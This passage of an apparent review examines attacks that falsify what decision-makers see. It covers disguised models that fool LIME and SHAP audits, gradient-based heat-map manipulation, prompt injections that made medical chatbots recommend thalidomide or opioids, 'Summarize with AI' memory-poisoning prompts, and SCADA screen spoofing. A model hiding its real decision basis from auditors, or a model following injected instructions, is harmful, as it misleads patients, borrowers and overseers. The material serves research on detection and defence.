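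"Fooling LIME and SHAP" attributes SHAP's partial resistance to its requirement that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its typical output. For example, a disguised model might refuse a woman with low repayments but approve every altered copy of her record, because the copies also have low repayments. Her repayments match the typical record, so they can't account for the refusal. If she differs from that record in 19 features, including her sex, SHAP assigns each one-nineteenth of the responsibility for the refusal, so her sex appears in the explanation but doesn't stand out.

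The disguise also takes some decisions out of the owner's control, because the harmless rule decides a real applicant's case whenever the detector mistakes her for a copy. The model built to fool SHAP matched the biased rule on only 80% of the German applicants. The model built to fool LIME matched it on all of them, but on the crime data such models did not fool SHAP, so an owner who wanted to discriminate would have to guess which method a checker would use.

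The attacker here is the model's owner, who wants customers and regulators to approve it. An outsider would have to replace the model, and someone with that much access could change the decisions directly.

### Newer methods against the same attack

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP weight. On data about criminal defendants, the product still identified race when detectors were accurate enough to defeat either method alone, and it failed gradually as their accuracy rose further. But the detectors came from attacks on LIME or SHAP, and the researchers acknowledge that a fair test needs one built for the combination. Multiplication may also introduce a weakness, because a zero weight from either method makes the product zero. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the disguise changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to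 0, so fooling LIME alone could remove race from the combined explanation.

Rule of Thumb, a method by Rawal and colleagues, does not use altered copies. It takes decisions the model has already made and learns how much each feature value helps to predict them when other features are hidden at random. It sends the model no queries, so a detector has no queries to recognise. The researchers repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues in ten experiments on lending and criminal justice data. Rule of Thumb ranked the concealed feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5%, with one exception.

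This is strong evidence of resistance to an attack that depends on altered queries, but an owner could attack differently, for example by withholding revealing past decisions. Rule of Thumb also measures what predicts a decision, which may not be what caused it. If women in the data tend to have lower incomes, income will help to predict refusals even when the model uses only sex.

The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that, under plausible conditions, an explanation method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one for some combinations of data and model. It adds that checking explanations can still be useful in practice.

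A system's owner may be able to mislead people using only true explanations. Some systems give *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what change would have led to a different decision. Suppose a woman who was refused a loan would have got it if she had been a man, or if she had earned €5,000 more. Both explanations are true, but the owner can show her only the second and hide that her sex affected the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this kind of selection and cites work showing that no detection method can eliminate "fairwashing", the practice of making a model look fairer than it is.

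An attacker can also alter a model's outputs after it has run. The attacks in *The Unseen Hand* (2026) make small random changes to scores and rankings. These changes resemble natural variation and make it harder for SHAP to show the influence of protected features such as race or sex. An auditor who inspected only the model would not find the changes.

### Heat maps that change while the prediction stays the same

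For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence on the prediction. Many heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the heat map looks like by making faint changes to the image. Their program adjusts the image over a few thousand steps to minimise:

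(difference between heat map and target)² + γ × (change in the model's output)²

The weight γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. In one example, the target was a picture of a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated, and the sentence appeared in the heat map. The researchers tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The new heat maps closely resembled their targets, and the predicted class never changed.

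This can happen even in a model with two input pixels. Suppose the model outputs the larger value. If the values are 1.00 and 0.99, the output is 1.00 and only the first pixel affects it, so the explanation colours only that pixel. If each value changes by just 0.01, to 0.99 and 1.00, the output is still 1.00 but the explanation colours only the second pixel. Image networks contain many sharp switches like this one.

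Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing the switches when calculating the heat map. In the two-pixel model, the amount of smoothing they recommend would give each pixel about half the colour both before and after the change. The explanation would then be stable, but it would no longer show which pixel set the output. In their tests, smoothing recovered the original heat maps and made heat maps much harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the smoothing.

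Their attack requires the network's internal weights, which a hospital's supplier would normally keep secret. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and explanations. The program finds the model's second choice for an image, such as "cat" when the first choice is "dog". It then takes a clear example of that second class and faintly blends into the original image the features that the example's heat map marks as important.

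The attack's effectiveness depends on the network. With a 3% blend of the top tenth of features, it changed one type of explanation by 72% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, while random noise changed it by 32%. For ResNet-18, an older design, the figures were 38% and 35%. Pesce and colleagues conclude that their method significantly outperforms noise, but for this type of explanation on ResNet-18 the advantage was small, and at the weakest settings noise had the larger effect. An explanation that random noise can change by a third has a design fault even without an attack. The method is less precise than Dombrowski and colleagues' method because it disrupts the heat map without controlling the result.

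A model's owner can falsify heat maps without altering any image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives the mathematical reason. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, so the owner can retrain a model to give the same answers on real photographs but react differently to slight departures from them. Gradient-based heat maps partly reflect those reactions. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes models trained to produce misleading heat maps that colour the edges of an image and leave the centre blank. It proposes a heat map based on the model's full decision, because the standard version explains the score for only one class.

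Another recent proposal, SRD, did better than five older methods when its developers attacked all six while holding the model's output steady. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) reports that SRD's heat maps stayed closest to the originals among methods that work at full image resolution. In one picture, SRD still marked the goldfish after the other methods had lost it. These results show greater resistance to one attack, which is useful but not a guarantee.

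### Injected advice and invented evidence

After a prompt injection, the attacker's text influences the language model's whole answer, so the attacker can try to change any part of it, such as the recommended next step, the sources, a link or how confident the answer sounds. The same mechanism could distort the summary that a software agent shows when it asks a person to approve an action.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often injection produced dangerous recommendations. The researchers simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, using 12 medical scenarios. A program added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment in 108 conversations, and another 108 had no injection. Some instructions used the patient's situation to promote red ginseng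 or an opioid. For most of the more dangerous advice, the researchers supplied invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts attributed to reputable sources.

The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the conversations without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked conversation. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, but all three times it was tested with a pregnant patient and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, it refused to recommend the drug. The models kept giving the manipulated advice in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations after the patient asked about safety.

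The paper reports a 91.7% success rate for extremely harmful scenarios, but its list of scenarios implies 42 successes in 45 attempts, or 93.3%. The paper appears to have swapped the figures for "high" and "extremely high" harm, which makes little practical difference.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. None recommended it without the injection. Five successes in five attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as about 50%, so the test shows that the larger models were vulnerable but only roughly how often. The researchers ran the test in October 2025 and warn that later model updates may change the results.

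The access assumed in the experiments matters more than the exact percentages. The program altered the user's own message, and in the test of larger models it imitated malicious code in the user's browser. An attacker with that much control could also rewrite the model's reply on the screen without influencing the model. Injection still has the advantage that the model can adapt the false advice to the patient's next question.

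*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack closer to the referral letter in the sepsis example. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, for example in invisible characters, file metadata or an image. The study's 2024 preprint describes giving models an image of a cancerous liver lesion with an instruction to ignore the lesion. Many people can add a document or image to a patient's record, so this attack needs much less access than one that requires control of a browser.

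It might also be hard to recognise. All the models in the preprint sometimes hallucinated a spleen, kidneys or pancreas, so a clinician who discovered that one of them had missed a lesion could reasonably blame an ordinary error.

Lee and colleagues counted unsafe recommendations, so their success rates don't cover subtler changes to links or tone. Changes in tone could still matter, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people thought an answer was more likely to be right when the model wrote that it was sure.

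### A control screen that shows a false picture of the plant

Operators in an electricity control room see the network through a screen that regularly requests readings from controllers, which are small computers at the switches. Kleinmann, Amichay and colleagues (2017), in *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems*, put an attack tool between the screen and the controllers. They worked in an electric company's test laboratory with real control-room software, 11 real controllers and another controller that simulated the power lines.

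In the simplest attack, the tool changed the current and voltage readings from six controllers to zero. The screen showed a dead power line, although the line was working normally. An operator would usually respond by disconnecting the line from its substation and supplying it from a neighbouring line, which here would be unnecessary and possibly harmful.

A more elaborate attack exploited that response. When the operator clicked to open a switch, the tool changed the command to "close", and vice versa. It also adjusted the readings so that each action seemed to work. By the end, the screen showed normal current while the simulated customers had no power. Stuxnet also sent operators normal readings while it damaged equipment, but here the attacker needs the operator's help to do the damage.

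A third version altered only the screen's requests and left the controllers' replies untouched. The controllers then sent accurate readings of the wrong quantities, and the screen displayed them under the usual labels.

Kleinmann and colleagues argue that monitoring software could not detect the first two attacks, because every message had a normal size, timing and format and the false readings looked like an ordinary fault. Standard network monitoring could have detected the technique they used to get between the screen and the controllers, but they assumed that a real attacker would evade it. The attacker would also need detailed knowledge of the plant to fake a believable fault.

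Control centres often run software that checks for contradictory readings, but an attacker can evade it by changing several readings so that they still agree. In an invented example, 100 megawatts enter a substation, and 60 and 40 leave it on two lines. If the attacker changes the reading of 60 to 80, the measured outflow exceeds the inflow by 20 and an alarm sounds. If the attacker also changes the inflow reading to 120, the numbers balance again. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) reports that attacks of this general kind on advanced grid software corrupted the chosen measurements without triggering any bad-data alarms.

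### Where each falsification enters

These attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Demonstration | What the attacker needs | Where the falsification enters |
|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Control of the model | The model |
| *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*; *DiffGradCAM* | The ability to retrain the model | The model |
| *The Unseen Hand* | Control of the scores after the model has run | The model's output |
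| Dombrowski and colleagues | The image and the network's internal weights | The input image |
| Pesce and colleagues | The image and the model's predictions and explanations | The input image |
| Lee and colleagues | Control of the user's message on its way to the model | The text that the model reads |
| Clusmann and colleagues | The ability to add material that the model reads | The text or image that the model reads |
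| Kleinmann and colleagues | A position on the control network and detailed knowledge of the plant | The data travelling between controllers and screen |
| *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* | Control of several measurements and a model of the grid | The data entering the control software |

None of these attackers tampers with the explanation software or the program that draws the screen, so a hospital or power company could test both thoroughly and find that they work as designed. An attacker who controlled the explanation software could write any explanation they liked, which is roughly what Li and Yin's experiment assumed.

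### From a false output to a wrong decision

A successful demonstration shows that a false output can reach the screen, but the decision-maker still has to accept it for the attack to cause a wrong decision. If she would otherwise have decided correctly, the chance of a wrong decision is *s* · *a*, where *s* is the chance that the attack produces the false output and *a*, as before, is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. Lee and colleagues' study estimates *s* at 94.4%. If *a* were 0.40, a value invented for illustration, their attack would cause a wrong decision 38% of the time. If a pharmacist checked every prescription and *a* fell to 0.05, that would drop to about 5%. The study used simulated patients and no clinicians, so it can't show which figure is closer to what would happen in practice.

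Kleinmann and colleagues claim that their attacks "successfully fooled the operator", but they don't report how many operators took part, how experienced they were or whether they knew about the test. A real operator could telephone a crew near the line, or wonder why no customers had complained about a supposed power cut. Pesce and colleagues describe their altered images as undetectable by the human eye, but they measured this with a formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure.

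Even a perfectly faked explanation may have little effect if people ignore that part of the display. Jabbour's team found no clear benefit from showing clinicians image explanations, possibly because the clinicians paid them little attention. If so, a false heat map would probably do little harm. The effect would also depend on what the heat map showed. A radiologist would surely notice a sentence written across it but might not question a coloured patch that had moved from one lung to the other.

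Li and Yin provide some human evidence relevant to the lending attack, since false feature weights changed online participants' decisions. But they chose the weights to influence those participants, while Slack and colleagues' model only hides one reason by showing another. A loan officer might accept a biased refusal because high repayments sound like a good reason, or might accept it without reading the explanation. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show loan officers the same refusals with true and false explanations and compare how many they overturn.

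## Case reports, incident records and data from routine use

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories, where few participants made decisions with real consequences. A criminal case in Vermont concerns an altered display that doctors used while treating real patients.

### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic health records software for free and earned part of its income by building alerts that drug companies paid for. In January 2020 it admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that release the drug slowly. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion agreed was true, calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". Becker's Hospital Review's *Purdue Pharma reportedly unnamed opioid company in Practice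 Fusion kickback probe* names it as Purdue Pharma.

The manufacturer was worried that doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses. The companies first discussed a tool to check whether patients had a history of substance abuse, but they dropped that idea and designed an alert to raise sales. A Practice Fusion employee calculated that the manufacturer would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it paid. He told colleagues to leave this figure out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The $959,700 contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the manufacturer's products.

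The alert had three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The third was an instruction to create a follow-up plan, with a drop-down menu of nine options that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. The sixth option was opioid therapy, with "long-acting/extended release" in brackets.

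The menu is an example of misleading form in the earlier classification of effects. Doctors do use all of the treatments on it, and the alphabetical order looks neutral, but the menu listed extended-release opioids, a last resort, as if they were on a level with physical therapy. It appeared even for patients who had never taken an opioid. In March 2016, four months before the alert went live, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain. For patients who did need opioids, it advised starting with immediate-release drugs and keeping extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies read this guideline while designing the alert and left its recommendations out.

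Practice Fusion's role resembles that of Erin, the malicious chart designer in Correll and Heer's theory. The manufacturer's marketing staff also proposed edits. One staff member asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, because he thought it would prompt them to reassess the treatment later.

### What the alert did to prescribing

The alert went live in July 2016. By the end of November it had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients, and by spring 2019 it had fired about 230 million times. The contract price works out to roughly 0.4 cents per alert. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reported that the alerts stopped only when prosecutors told Practice Fusion that criminal charges were coming.

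Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The Department of Justice gives no figure for the difference, and the comparison was not randomized. Two of the alert's three parts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain, so the doctors who saw it most may have prescribed more opioids even without it. However, Practice Fusion accepted a statement that the alert led to additional prescriptions, and its presentation to the manufacturer described a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The case is strong evidence that someone manipulated a display to change decisions and fairly good evidence that decisions changed, but it can't show by how much.

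The effect may have been tiny for any one doctor. Practice Fusion predicted in its sales model that the manufacturer would gain 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. If the alert added no more patients than that, it changed treatment for about one in 2,700 of the patients it reached in its first five months. A doctor could not notice a change that small in her own practice. An attacker who profits from small changes across many patients can therefore gain even if the false output almost never changes treatment, whereas one who wants to harm a particular patient needs the clinician to accept it.

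Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlement also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Prosecutors alleged that the companies helped choose the guidelines behind these alerts and the criteria for showing them, and sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion did not admit the allegations about these alerts, and no court ruled on them.

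Much of the evidence of intent comes from internal emails. A safety reviewer who saw only the menu could reasonably have called it a design fault.

### False readings and blank screens

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It is the best-known case of an attacker feeding false readings to a plant's operators. *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, records that Stuxnet replayed earlier process input to the operators and altered the controllers' internal record of incoming and outgoing signals. This hid the attack and kept protective functions from working. The replayed readings had once been real, so none would necessarily have looked odd to the operators.

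The same entry lists Industroyer, malware for attacking electricity grids. One of its modules can send a status code that means a value is out of limits, which misleads operators about the state of the equipment's protective relays. Operators can then see trouble that doesn't exist, much like the dead power line in Kleinmann and colleagues' laboratory attack.

Other attackers have disabled the display. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020, since updated with newer cases) describes attacks on Poland's energy sector in 2025. The attackers wiped devices and damaged remote control units, protective relays and operators' workstations. The grid's distribution operators could then no longer communicate with the affected facility or see its state.

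In 2026, an attacker changed the passwords on controllers that US water utilities had connected to the internet. The utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers and the lift stations that pump sewage uphill. This took far less skill than Stuxnet, because the attacker didn't have to know what normal readings looked like or fake them.

A blank screen usually alerts operators to the problem, but replayed readings give them no reason to switch to manual operation. MITRE notes that the aluminium company Norsk Hydro made that switch when ransomware cut off its view of some production systems.

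This difference disappears with a tool that is normally silent, such as one that sends sepsis alerts. Deleting its output could deceive staff nearly as well as a replay and would take about as much effort as changing a password.

MITRE's entries briefly summarize technical reports. They establish what the attackers did to the equipment but contain very little information about how operators read their screens or what they decided, so they cannot provide a value for *a*.

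### Hidden instructions behind a "Summarize with AI" button

None of these cases involved an AI system, but Microsoft (2026) reported that companies try to plant lasting preferences in other people's AI assistants.

Many websites now offer a button marked "Summarize with AI". It opens the visitor's own assistant and fills in a request contained in the link's web address. In the cases Microsoft found, the request was for a summary but also included an instruction, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that keeps memories between conversations may store this as if the user had asked for it. Weeks later, when the user asks for advice on a purchase, the assistant may favour that company, and the user will probably not connect the advice with the button.

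Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, law and health. One prompt told the assistant to remember a health service as a source of expertise. Every case involved a real business, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free software that lets website owners easily add such a button. Its promoters advertise the software as a way to get cited by AI systems.

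These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviours in its assistant, Copilot. The report's most striking story, about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on poisoned advice, is invented. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these links, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies attempt prompt injection in public, but it doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision as a result.

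Users could find the hidden instruction if they looked. Hovering over the button reveals the full address, and the request appears in the assistant's input box, including the sentence about trusted sources. But people click a summary button to avoid reading, so they may not notice it.

The attackers in this case and in the Practice Fusion case were businesses looking for customers. Such a company may own the software or write the page that the assistant reads, so it doesn't need to break in, and it can describe what it does as marketing. A hospital that plans only for criminals and hostile states would overlook such companies.

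### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A display that nobody has tampered with can also lead trained people to a fatal decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

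A Patriot computer classifies objects on its radar partly by how they move. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar sets, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide. They checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

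Two features of the display resemble problems in the sepsis tools. A category such as "missile" doesn't show how narrowly the object met the criteria, just as a red alert doesn't show how far a score is above the threshold. The missing reply was ambiguous, like the empty cell in a patient list, because neither an enemy aircraft nor a friendly one with a faulty transmitter would reply.

The crew's habits made these faults more dangerous. The inquiry noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

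The crew had only a minute, which left little time to seek other evidence, and hesitation could have killed them if the object had been a missile. Their trust alone was therefore not to blame. Their training lowered *r* in the earlier formula but raised *a*. That trade-off is sensible under heavy missile attack but poor when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

### What carries over to AI tools

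Only one of the main cases involves AI in the current sense of the word.

| Case | Was AI involved? | What people saw | Evidence of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | No, the alert followed fixed rules | True options in a misleading arrangement | An admission and a higher prescribing rate, with no size given |
| Stuxnet | No | Old readings in place of current ones | Indirect, since the replay hid the attack |
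| Poland, 2025 | No | No readings from the facility | None in MITRE's entry |
| US water utilities, 2026 | No | No readings from some equipment | None in MITRE's entry |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Yes, language model assistants | Possibly biased recommendations | None |
| Patriot, 2003 | No, automated classification without machine learning | A friendly aircraft classified as a missile | Two aircraft shot down |

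The older cases apply to AI tools wherever the user is in the same position. A doctor choosing from a menu can't see why an option is there, whether a marketing department or a language model added it. An operator shown replayed readings can't tell from the screen that the plant has changed, and a clinician shown an old sepsis score as current can't tell from the screen that it is out of date.

The size of the harm in these cases can't be used to estimate the harm from attacks on AI decision support. Plant operators can check a false screen against gauges, noises and staff in the field, while a caseworker with an AI summary may have only the file that the model summarised. A language model can also write a different justification for each reader, which a fixed menu can't do.

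None of the cases shows an attacker deliberately wearing down people's trust in a good tool, although the theories and the bird experiment suggest that this could work. Either attackers haven't tried it, or people mistook the result for ordinary dissatisfaction with a bad product.

### What the OWASP incident record counts

Individual cases can't show how common a problem is. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, released a new edition of its ranked list of the ten main risks for applications that use large language models. For the first time, it compared expert opinion with a large set of incidents (OWASP, 2026).

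The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, its co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. In the final ranking, practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders didn't want a single unusual year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of specialists.

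Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the OWASP LLM Top 10. OWASP's definition, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis that quotes the list at length, reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and that no other risk had a wider gap between the two.

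Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. It still finished first overall, which a simple weighted average of the two ranks wouldn't produce. Ranked eleventh at best on incidents, it would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and a risk ranked second in both would average 2 and finish ahead. The project presumably combined scores or broad tiers, so the quarter weight on incidents doesn't translate directly into places on the list.

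OWASP explains the votes on misinformation by saying that practitioners were thinking of someone who believes a fluent chatbot. Companies now also feed model output into other software, which can act on a wrong answer. Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant reports a security flaw that doesn't exist and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Advait Patel, a security engineer, suggested to ReversingLabs that practitioners vote on what worries them, while the record measures what has caused harm.

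The way incidents become known may also explain part of the gap. A false answer is easy to recognise once somebody checks it, and a database of AI harms exists to collect such failures. A successful prompt injection may leave nothing visible except a false answer, so unless someone finds the hidden instruction, whoever reports the incident will describe it as a model's mistake. Some attacks may therefore be counted as misinformation, which would make misinformation look more common and prompt injection rarer than they are.

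OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with defences strong enough to explain the low count. OWASP (2026) says it used the evidence to "sharpen" its priorities, and it gave the incidents modest weight, which is appropriate for data with these weaknesses.

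The main difficulty for studying interface threats is that the misinformation category combines errors with attacks, and people's decisions with software actions. It would include both a lawyer who cites an invented case and a program that deletes a file because of a false report. The category's high rank in the record supports the view that credible false output often causes trouble, but it doesn't show how often a person made the wrong decision or how often anyone intended the outcome.

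Incident records can also contain mistakes that no attacker introduced. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) states that the case implicated more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies. An analyst who relied on the summary would overstate the number of companies by more than half.

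### Overridden alerts and unchecked answers

Hospitals collect a more routine kind of evidence each time a clinician dismisses an alert. The override rate, which is the share of alerts that staff dismiss, looks like a direct measure of distrust. In the earlier notation it combines two different things:

override rate = e·(1 − a) + (1 − e)·r

An override rate counts both the false alerts that staff correctly dismiss and the true alerts that they should have followed. About 80% of COMPOSER's sepsis alerts were false at its planned setting, so a nurse who dismissed all the false alerts and no others would have an override rate of about 80%. A nurse who dismissed four in five alerts without reading them would have the same rate, but she would miss about four in five of the real cases that COMPOSER flagged.

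To tell these nurses apart, somebody has to judge which alerts were right. Nanji, Slight and colleagues did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), an older study that is still useful because it measured both how often prescribers overrode alerts and how often the overrides were appropriate. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 medication alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

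The average hides a large difference between types of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. These figures imply that prescribers wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

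The same figures could hide an attack. If an intruder added enough false sepsis alerts to raise *e* from 80% to 90%, the perfect nurse's override rate would also rise from 80% to 90%. Her manager might conclude that she had become careless and wrongly order her to follow more alerts.

Assistants that write text seldom record whether users checked the output, so researchers have to ask them. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

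The respondents were employees of all kinds, many of whom presumably used AI for drafting and searching, where a mistake may do little harm. Someone who skipped the check once could give the same answer as someone who never checks, so the 66% is not the share of outputs that people leave unchecked. Clinicians might report fewer skipped checks, either because they are more careful or because they are less willing to admit skipping them.

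The figure for mistakes is probably too low, since people can report only the errors they discovered. Survey respondents are even less likely to report a falsehood that an attacker designed to go unnoticed.

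## Trials of defences

If people often accept AI output without checking it, one remedy is an interface that makes them check. Researchers have tested several such interfaces, but mostly against a model's own mistakes or planted errors that imitate them. An attacker can study a defence and work around it, so a defence that works against mistakes may not work against an attack.

### Making people answer first

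Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt a quick judgement so that a person has to think. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

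The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion at once. The forcing designs made people commit to their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced how often people chose the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48%, and raised how often they found the right one from 8% to 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

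Over all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). They did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered their success from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions.

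The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the trial doesn't show that answering first is the best kind of forcing. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people rated the designs that protected them best worse than the others. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex, but their trust in the AI and their willingness to use the system frequently were not significantly lower.

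Forcing has also failed in a more serious task, judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In an experiment with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* nevertheless recommends that clinicians make an independent first assessment and practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. Both steps are sensible, but a trial about carbohydrates can't show how much they would help on a hospital ward.

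### Adapting the display to the user's trust

Forcing might have fewer drawbacks if a system used it only when a person was likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was correct. Any benefit was therefore in addition to any benefit from answering first.

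Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10 after every problem, so the system did not have to estimate it. When the last rating was below 5, the system added an explanation supporting its answer. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason tested the two interventions separately and then together. In the separate tests, they compared the adaptive system with one that never showed explanations and one that always did, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each group.

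Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The paper's summary reports up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, but these figures come from different experiments. Supporting explanations at low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% across three settings: lay people with a well-calibrated AI, lay people with an overconfident AI, and doctors. Counter-explanations at high trust improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The 38% and 20% figures both exclude all problems on which the person's first answer already matched the AI's or trust was outside the relevant range.

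"Inappropriate reliance" can mislead as a measure because it adds the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted to the share of right ones that they rejected, with equal weight whatever the AI's error rate. A defence that lowered the first share by 10 points and raised the second by 5 would look like an improvement even if the AI were so accurate that the defence caused more mistakes than it prevented. Accuracy is therefore a more informative measure, and it did improve.

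Another test used a real language model with 30 lay people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, the adaptive system raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. With the system, people with high trust accepted 42.4% of wrong answers instead of 56.4%, and people with low trust rejected 44.4% of right answers instead of 65.1%.

Constantly showing explanations worked less well, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a 10-second forced pause when trust was high. The pause reduced overreliance, but they tested it only on lay people. Supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait before the final answer, so the wait may account for some of the explanations' benefit.

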